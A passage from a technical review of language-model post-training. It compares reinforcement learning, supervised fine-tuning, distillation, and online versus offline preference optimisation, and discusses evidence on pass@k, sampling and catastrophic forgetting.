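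The objection applies to a fixed reward model. New human labels add information, and so does a program that tests code or checks answers against a key. But for the original sampling loop, the theorem implies that fresh samples should bring no improvement given the same comparisons and starting model, which experiments can test.

### Answers the policy never samples

When a program scores the responses, the policy may rarely produce one that earns a reward. Suppose it gives the only correct answer to a hard problem with probability 0.001. The chance that 16 samples include that answer is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of cases, the whole group scores 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. PPO's value model helps little, because it soon learns to predict 0, and a score of 0 then produces no prediction error. On average, the policy would need 1,000 samples to produce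 its first correct answer.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model has most to learn from problems just beyond its ability, but these problems are also the most likely to produce such groups. Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports the effect in a small experiment on physics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model almost never solved. The reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a correct answer to it.

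A demonstration supplies the missing answer directly. If the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and the correct answer has probability 0.001 and is the only one that scores 1, the gradient of expected reward with respect to that answer's number is $0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.001. The SFT gradient is 0.999, a thousand times larger. If SFT raises the answer's probability to 10%, the chance that 16 samples include it rises from 1.6% to 81%, so RL can reinforce it. This is one of the main reasons for starting PPO from an SFT model.

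How many demonstrations a policy needs depends on what it can already do. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, without SFT, on the hypothesis that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same approach did not meaningfully improve the AIME accuracy of two much smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began training its main model, R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

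A handful of demonstrations may be enough if developers choose them well. Cai and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems near the limit of what the model could solve, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them. They ran SFT on these solutions and then GRPO on a larger set of problems. The share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas GRPO without the teacher's solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence against the claim that RL cannot go beyond its starting point, but the method still needs some answers from outside the policy.

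### Copying a stronger model

Fixed data does especially well when a stronger model writes it, a practice known as distillation. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on 800,000 outputs from R1. It trained another by RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that each solved in a single attempt:

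| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The same pattern has appeared at a larger scale in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied RL directly to pretrained models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. SFT on reasoning from an RL-trained expert made the smaller model at least as good as a long RL run of its own had.

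These results are strong evidence that RL is a poor way to train a small model when a much better one is available to copy. They are weaker evidence against RL itself, because the teacher models learned to reason from RL on their own samples. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. DeepSeek similarly wrote that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. It also expected that RL after distillation could substantially improve the small models.

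DeepSeek found that models trained on the outputs of a good teacher model consistently outperformed models trained directly on human-generated data, so the results don't help the case for human demonstrations either.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL can reinforce only the responses a model samples, it might make the model more reliable without teaching it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models they had started from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

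An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found that base models could solve nearly all the problems that their RL-trained versions could. The result varied little across the six RL algorithms they tried, including PPO and GRPO. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Because a model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24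 of the 25 problems they checked from one school mathematics set.

In reply, Wen and colleagues argued that checking only the final answer is too weak a test, and that RL improves the reasoning behind the answer. Liu and colleagues instead trained a model called ProRL for much longer and reported that it could solve problems its base model could not. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL's results as mixed, with lasting gains on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

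Later work has cast doubt on how often base models overtake RL-trained ones. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) retested nine public RL-trained models, including four from the study by Yue and colleagues. The statistical test checked whether each model led its base model with few attempts per problem but trailed it with many. At the usual limits on response length, only one model passed, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for the number of tests. Some of the tests had too few problems to detect a small loss. The length limits also distorted the comparison, because base models ran out of tokens more often and unfinished answers count as wrong.

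Using 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, Chen Yang did find the pattern in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of which was ProRL, but not in two with 7 billion. Both smaller models' losses came from 33 problems, about 3% of the total, that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the RL-trained model never solved. On many of these, the RL-trained model had converged on a single wrong answer. The base model solved two of the AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

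Other researchers have found few problems that only the RL-trained model can solve. Shan Yang compared 20 released models with their starting models, sampling eight answers to each problem. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to a model's score on any test set. The rest of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit and from being right more often. All 20 starting models could already reason at length, most of them through distillation, which may have left less for RL to add. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts.

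RL does widen the range of problems a model can solve to some extent. When Tang, Cao and colleagues trained their trillion-parameter model, its success rate within 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They call these two phases discovery and sharpening. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that training on hard problems can extend what a model is able to solve, but that the model forgets some easier ones. This could explain why studies that count only the total number of problems solved reach different conclusions. *What Broke & Why* states that RL does not expand a model's abilities, citing a fall in success within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Losing one problem in a set of 30 would produce the same fall.

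The evidence by late 2026 therefore supports a moderate version of the original claim. In the public models researchers can test, RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though it also adds a few new ones and removes a few old ones. Nearly all of these tests used problems with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about RLHF with a learned reward model.

Chen Yang also compared RL and fixed data directly. Starting from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, Yang trained four versions with GRPO on 8,000 problems and a fifth with SFT on reference solutions to 1,405 of them. On 3,000 new problems, the GRPO versions fell behind the base model after roughly 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the SFT version had solved 24 more. The GRPO versions' losses were small, and only one of the four passed the full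 statistical test. GRPO also cut the number of different answers per problem from about 18 to 4, compared with 9 after SFT.

Wider coverage is useful only if something can pick the right answer out of many attempts. On a single attempt, the order was reversed, with the best-documented GRPO version raising the base model's success rate by 23 points and SFT raising it by 12.

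## Whether sampling helps when the human data is the same

Chen Yang's experiments used problems with checkable answers. When a fixed reward model scores the samples instead, training directly on the human comparisons should in theory work as well as sampling. Several research groups tested this in 2024 and 2025 by training both ways on the same comparisons.

### One set of comparisons, used in two ways

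Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed of these tests in 2024. They used four public sets of human comparisons: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Like Gao and colleagues in their work on over-optimisation, they used a large model in place of human judges. They trained this 11-billion-parameter model on the human comparisons, then used it to relabel them all and to evaluate the finished policies. The training labels and the final test therefore followed the same standard.

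The policies had 770 million parameters and started from the same SFT model. For offline training, the researchers used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, they trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs. The policy then wrote two responses to a prompt, the preference model picked the better one, and the policy trained on that comparison.

Both kinds of training used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO. IPO looks at how far the policy has separated the two responses since SFT:

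$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\beta\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is zero when $\Delta$ is 5, where the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's is about 148 times what it was after SFT. DPO's loss instead keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. Using IPO for both also ruled out PPO's value model and clipping as causes of any difference.

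A policy that has drifted further from the SFT model may do better or worse just because it is further along the over-optimisation curve. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They used a single configuration for online training, with 4,000 updates on 32 pairs each, but tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for offline training, with up to 20,000 updates. Online training still did better at most KL divergences, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

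Online training also has to generate text and train a preference model, so runs with equal KL divergence don't necessarily use equal compute. The test prompts came from the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about how either kind of policy handles new prompts.

### Why the order of the data matters

Online policies may do better because they see a wider range of responses. To check this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on those pairs in random order. The new policy had the same data as the online one, but on most datasets it did little better than policies trained on the original fixed pairs. Mild shuffling did no harm, so it is apparently enough for the pairs to come from a policy close to the current one.

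Better responses did not help either. The researchers used the final online policy, which was much better than the SFT model, to generate both responses in every pair, and used the 11-billion-parameter model to label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. In theory, IPO should produce a policy that improves on whichever policy generated the data, but the theory assumes that the data could include any possible response, and a single trained policy generates only a small part of that range.

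Both failures may have the same cause. IPO compares two responses only with each other, not with what the policy would otherwise write. Suppose the SFT model would write the better response once in a trillion attempts and the worse one even less often. If training makes the better one 148 times as likely and doesn't change the probability of the worse one, the loss is zero, but the policy still writes the better response only about once in seven billion attempts. Its usual answers might hardly change.

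In another test that supports this, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. Pairing SFT responses with responses from the policy after 800 updates worked better than pairing responses from the policy after 800 updates with those from the policy after 4,000. The original datasets were also hard to improve on. The SFT model had trained on both responses in every original pair, so it wrote similar text, and those pairs were close to on-policy when training began.

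The result also depends on the loss. Best-of-two training applies SFT to only the better response in each pair. With this loss, shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as live sampling. The order may have mattered less because SFT directly raises the probability of a rare response, whatever happens to the probability of the worse one. Fresh pairs still beat the original fixed pairs on two of the three datasets Tang and colleagues reported for this loss.

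Chatbot Arena was the exception. With best-of-two training, its fixed pairs did as well as fresh ones, and slightly better far from the SFT model. With IPO, shuffled online data came close to live sampling on this dataset too. Neither result lets developers avoid sampling altogether, because the shuffled data has to come from an online run.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also rank responses. It ranks higher the one whose probability has risen more, or fallen less, since SFT. Tang and colleagues measured how often these rankings matched those of the 11-billion-parameter judge on the original pairs. Offline policies matched 60% to 70% of the time. Online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than chance, yet wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to the quality of the responses they wrote.

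Offline training can improve the policy's ranking of responses without making the good ones more common. Suppose two responses each have a probability of 10%, and training reduces the better one to 5% and the worse one to 1%. The policy now ranks them correctly by a wide margin, but it writes the better one half as often. The other 14 percentage points of probability have gone to other responses, which may be good or bad. In the experiments, the probability of the preferred responses fell in every kind of training, and fell most in offline training.

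Online training does less to make a policy rank the old pairs correctly, because it uses the policy's current responses. Once the policy rarely produces a poor response, that response largely disappears from its training data. Even so, the online policies could not rank their own new responses better than chance. A fully optimised policy could, which suggests that all of them were far from the optimum.

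The separate preference model ranked pairs more accurately than policies of the same size, with 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data. Part of this advantage may have come from processing both responses together, whereas a policy computes a probability for each one separately. Online training therefore had a more accurate ranking model than offline training, but that model became less accurate as the online policy drifted during the run.

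### Where the best answers lie

Sampling should matter less if the starting policy already writes the best answers often. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this with comparisons decided by response length. In one task, the shorter response always won, so the ideal response was far from what the starting model wrote. In another, the winner was the response closest to the dataset's average length, and the starting model already tended to write responses of about that length.

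They trained a reward model on each set of comparisons and then ran PPO. To vary how current the samples were, they had the policy generate between 64 and 256 responses at a time, then made one update for every 64. The policy lag was therefore zero updates with 64 responses and up to three with 256.

When shorter responses won, the more current samples gave faster learning and shorter responses. When average length won, they made no clear difference. They help in the first task because the model shortens its responses gradually. A model that usually writes 200 words will almost never write 20, but it will sometimes write 150. Once 150 is normal, it will sometimes write 100, and the reward model can favour those responses in turn. A fixed set of responses from the starting model contains few of these shorter responses.

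In a third task, shorter responses won again, but the researchers truncated 95% of the responses in the comparisons so that they no longer resembled the starting model's text. Current samples made an even larger difference to how fast the learned reward rose. The researchers also compared DPO on fixed pairs with a version that ranked fresh responses using the reward model. Fresh pairs led to faster learning and a better final policy in both tasks that rewarded short responses. When responses of average length won, all the methods performed about the same.

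Ordinary preference data is probably more like the tasks that rewarded short responses, except that people tend to prefer answers longer than the starting model's. More current samples again produced better results for a 1.4-billion-parameter model in a more realistic test on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. A smaller distance between typical and ideal answers could also explain why Chatbot Arena was an exception for Tang and colleagues, but neither group tested this explanation.

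Training on fixed pairs can still raise the probability of good responses. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, DPO lowered the probability of both responses in each pair for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of answers from GPT-4 and other models, it raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other. The researchers attribute this to the model's larger size and the greater difference between the two answers in each pair.

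### Responses outside the comparisons

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned DPO's lack of control over responses outside its dataset into a theorem about coverage. Coverage here means that there is a number $C$ for which

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt and response. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model, the final policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

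For DPO, the inequality has to hold for every possible policy $\pi$, including one that always gives the reference model's rarest response. If that response has a probability of one in a trillion, $C$ is a trillion and the guarantee is useless. For online RLHF, the inequality only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so $C$ can be much smaller. The penalty for drift enforces that limit. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy's KL divergence cannot exceed $2R/\beta$.

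This limit can be very loose. It is 100 with scores between −1 and 1 and InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02. The theorem also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, which developers can enforce by clipping them. DPO's implicit reward is unbounded because the logarithm of a probability ratio can grow indefinitely.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed the effect in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the comparisons. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low.

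If this is the main weakness of offline training, fresh samples should help even when nothing scores them. Song and colleagues tried this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It applies DPO's loss to the fixed pairs and uses fresh responses only to measure and limit drift. The table gives results on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
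|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also beat DPO on general chat with Llama 3 8B, with a win rate of 30.7% to DPO's 28.4% on a length-corrected version of the AlpacaEval benchmark. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Fresh samples can therefore help without new human judgements, because they show what the policy has started to write. But HyPO's summaries had a lower win rate than those published for PPO, so controlling drift did not account for the whole difference.

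The samples help HyPO because each one is weighted by how far its probability has moved. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that samples can be worthless without this weighting. It analyses a version of SPIN, a method that treats each human demonstration as the better response and the policy's own response as the worse one. With a linear loss, the policy's own responses contribute zero on average, so the expected update is the same as in SFT.

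### PPO against DPO in practice

Xu and colleagues also compared PPO with DPO on full-sized tasks. This comparison is closer to ordinary RLHF, but it changes both the algorithm and the source of the responses. They then tested iterated DPO, in which the policy repeatedly generates new responses, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Comparing iterated DPO with ordinary DPO gives a better idea of what sampling contributes.

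One task used Llama 2 7B and more than 30,000 comparisons, each with labels for safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness scores below are relative to a published model trained for the same task:

| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO after SFT on general instructions | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
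| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after SFT on general instructions | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Much of DPO's poor result came from unhelpful pairs and a starting model that didn't match the data. The researchers could fix both problems without sampling during training, but none of the fixed datasets produced a model as safe and as helpful as PPO's. Iterated DPO made the model safe but left it less helpful than PPO's.

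On general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%. Sampling therefore removed some of DPO's disadvantage, and the rest presumably came from other differences between the algorithms.

The largest gaps appeared on programming problems, where test cases supplied new information about each program. Sampling was still not enough to make iterated DPO work. On one set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT, 3.2% after iterated DPO and 22.4% after PPO. After ordinary DPO, the model solved none and often wrote meaningless fragments of code.

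PPO also needed careful tuning to succeed. With batches of 64, it cut the same model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0% on introductory problems from another set. Rescaling the advantages brought the rate back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A badly tuned PPO run can easily make fixed data look better, which may have affected the early comparisons that favoured DPO.

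Yu and colleagues found that 10,000 fresh pairs helped almost as much as a much larger fixed dataset, but their experiment also added new information. A separate judge model, Pair-RM, ranked the fresh responses, so the pairs could reflect preferences that were not in the fixed data. The fresh pairs also improved only chat. With them, the average score on a group of knowledge and reasoning tests stayed at 55.3, while expanding the fixed dataset from 10,000 pairs to 100,000 raised it to 56.0.

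### Judging can be easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) raises the information objection and proposes an answer. Its experiments kept the two kinds of training as similar as possible. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and trained on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The DPO loss and settings were also the same throughout. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair.

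GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on pairs of the SFT model's own summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the human comparisons, then on pairs of the new policy's own summaries | 59.3% | 59.4% |

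Training on the model's own summaries added about six points at both sizes, with the same number of updates. A second pass over the human comparisons raised the smaller model only to 52.2%. The policy wrote all its summaries before the updates began, so the gain did not require PPO's continuous sampling. This result fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data works best when it is close to what the starting policy produces.

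The researchers had spent a lot of time tuning ordinary DPO, which helps explain why their 49.7% is higher than the 46.4% that HyPO achieved with a model of the same size on the same summarisation task. The two teams used different judges, and Song and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that the training setup can matter as much as sampling.

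Several explanations for the six-point advantage fit the results poorly. Both kinds of training used the same penalty for drift, so a better penalty could not be the whole reason. Generating summaries for almost three times as many posts barely improved the result, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. The advantage was also not limited to reward models trained on varied text. When all the pairs came from the SFT model and GPT-4o labelled them, another round of training on fresh summaries still improved the DPO policy.

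The researchers favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze. To judge a path, a model only has to learn that the path should reach the exit without going through a wall, and a few examples might be enough. To find a path from anywhere in the maze, a policy has to know which way to go at every point, which takes many more examples if it learns from them directly. But with a good judge, the policy can try different paths and learn from the results without any more human examples.

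On this account, sampling is a way to find the policy behaviour that the judge's rule implies. Offline training can settle on any policy that fits the comparisons, including one that no simple rule would rate best. Training a judge first and then a policy to satisfy it limits the search to policies that are best according to some simple judge.

In textbook learning theory, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a narrower search could need less data. If there were a million possible policies but only a thousand were best under some simple scoring rule, searching only those thousand would need about half as many comparisons. The researchers note that such bounds often predict neural networks' behaviour poorly, and that a reward model as large as the policy could represent just as many rules. Their argument therefore depends on networks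 tending to learn simple rules from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones.

DPO's implicit reward is harder to learn than an ordinary reward model because DPO has to express it through the policy's token probabilities. To give the first word of a summary the right probability, the policy has to account for all the ways the summary could continue and how good each would be. An ordinary reward model only has to score the finished text. When the researchers trained both on the same comparisons, the ordinary reward model was more accurate on new pairs and better at choosing the best of many summaries.

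The information objection is correct about how much human judgement the comparisons contain, but training methods may differ in how much of it they recover. The equivalence proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training does not, and learning a reward model first may make a good policy easier to find.

### Making judging as hard as writing

If this explanation is right, a small reward model should judge summaries about as well as a large one. In the experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy did select summaries of nearly the same quality as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. Tang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a 770-million-parameter preference model was enough to give online training an advantage even when the policy had 11 billion parameters.

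The explanation also implies that sampling should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this by making the writing easier. The model wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53, so it had very little to plan. GPT-4o supplied the example summaries and the preferences. After DPO, a further round of training on the policy's own summaries raised its win rate by at most about one point.

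In another test, the researchers made the judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. A perfect judge would need the human summary for every post, and a model that had those summaries could simply copy them. Training on fresh summaries did not improve the score, but a second pass over the original pairs raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

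Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement after DPO, regardless of how hard they are to judge. In the ROUGE-L test, the learned reward model scored summaries of new posts without access to the human summaries, so it may have been too inaccurate to help any policy. A stronger test would make judging harder while keeping the reward model accurate, or vary the difficulty gradually and check whether the benefit changes with it.

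With enough human comparisons, the advantage of sampling should also disappear, since offline training would eventually have examples of everything the policy needs to know. The researchers could not confirm this, because the gap between online and offline training stayed roughly constant when they reduced the number of comparisons. They conclude that the full dataset, about 93,000 comparisons, is probably far too small for the advantage to fade.

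### Larger models and longer tasks

These experiments are old by the standards of the field, and their models are small. The largest policy trained from preferences had 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as they increased the policy from 770 million parameters to 11 billion, and it was unclear whether it would eventually close. On two of the three datasets they tested, training on shuffled online data caught up faster, so the order of the data may matter less for large models. They kept the preference model at 770 million parameters throughout. A larger one would probably have improved the online policies further, but it would have needed more compute.

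*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* predicts that sampling will help more on tasks that require long-range planning, such as conversations with many turns or work by software agents, because finding a good sequence of actions is much harder than recognising one. Xie and colleagues found almost no such benefit on long agent tasks. But their students learned from teachers that could already do the tasks, and the fixed data contained complete solutions. Their experiment therefore did not test the case in which people can only say which of two attempts is better and the model has to find good attempts.

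## Whether training on its own samples makes a model forget less

A model that learns chemistry from new examples may get worse at writing code, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several papers argue that on-policy training protects against this. They reason that updates on the model's own responses only change how often it writes things it already writes, while imitation pulls it towards text it might never have produced. Imitation would therefore change the model more and be more likely to damage its other abilities.

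Suppose a model answers "What is 7 × 8?" in one of three ways, two of them correct. RL rewards both correct answers equally, but the teacher for SFT happens to prefer full sentences.

| | "56" | "The answer is 56." | "54" | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| After RL | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.69 |
| After SFT | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

Both methods remove the mistake, but SFT also changes a habit that didn't need fixing. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that when answers are either right or wrong, an idealised policy-gradient method converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. The proof requires the set of possible policies to have a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack. Real RL also tends to narrow the choice among good answers, so the 80 to 20 split is a best case.

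### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. For RL they used GRPO with a reward for success and no penalty for drift. The SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Because a badly chosen learning rate can make any method appear to cause more forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach between learning the new task and forgetting.

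Scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as RL improved the new skill, but they fell with SFT. The drop was steepest for mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. This may be partly because R1's long chains of reasoning look very little like what a small Qwen model writes.

RL differs from SFT both in where its text comes from and in its use of bad answers. To separate the two, the researchers trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

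| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed answers | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

REINFORCE with these rewards amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled during training. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. So, at least on this one task, the reduced forgetting came from training on the model's own samples rather than from the negative examples, which Lai and colleagues had credited.

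The researchers also looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under any training method. They used a network small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. They trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a label for an even image, and tracked how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the parameter changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

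This correlation could have a common cause, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its starting point and ran SFT on those, and the network forgot less than it did with RL. If that result carries over to language models, on-policy sampling protects old abilities only because it tends to find a nearby solution, and a developer who could write down that solution would not need to sample. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unexplained why a large shift on one task should damage another.

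In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested it on the other two tasks as well as harder mathematics and safety. Models forgot the most after SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the least after GRPO. Turning off GRPO's penalty for drift made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

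A third method fell in between. The starting model answered the training prompts once, and SFT ran on the correct answers. This data is on-policy only for the first update, and for a similar gain on the new task, the model lost much more of its other abilities than it did with GRPO. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting. So the samples need to be refreshed during training, though apparently not after every update.

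### How much of the forgetting comes from the settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran some of these experiments and found that much of SFT's forgetting disappeared when they trained more gently. They used the training data that Chen, Razin and colleagues had released and changed only the learning rate and the batch size. In each cell below, the first number is the gain on the new task and the second is the average change on five other tests, both in percentage points:

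| Llama 3 model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8 billion, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1 billion, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1 billion, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

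In the first row, a 33-point drop disappeared without any change to the data or the loss function. GRPO still had an advantage with the 1-billion-parameter models, but it was far smaller than under the original settings.

Chen, Razin and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well, even over more epochs. Batch size may explain why Joshi and colleagues got a different result. For general knowledge, they cut it from 128 examples to 16, which gives eight times as many small updates in each epoch.

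Joshi and colleagues' criticism applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which already compared many settings and whose experiments they did not rerun. Still, the two papers report conflicting results on the same chemistry questions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT could not reach high accuracy on them without substantial forgetting in Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 points on a broader set of tests of its earlier abilities. The papers' demonstrations and tests differed, and neither paper resolves the conflict.

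Gentle SFT may work for the reason *RL's Razor* gives, since smaller steps could leave the model closer to where it started. But the reruns rule out the stronger claim that SFT forgets because its data is off-policy.

On-policy training did keep one practical advantage. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own text under the guidance of a copy of itself that has the demonstration in its prompt. When they tuned both methods for old and new abilities together, the two performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. This is useful because the researchers found no warning sign of forgetting in the training loss or the size of the parameter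 changes, so a developer has to test the old abilities to find out whether they have survived. But self-distillation took about 1.9 times as much computing for training as SFT.

With either method, most of the losses were on tests that require the model to write something, such as code or a worked solution. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. The models may have kept more of their knowledge than their written answers showed.

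### Learning a teacher's style

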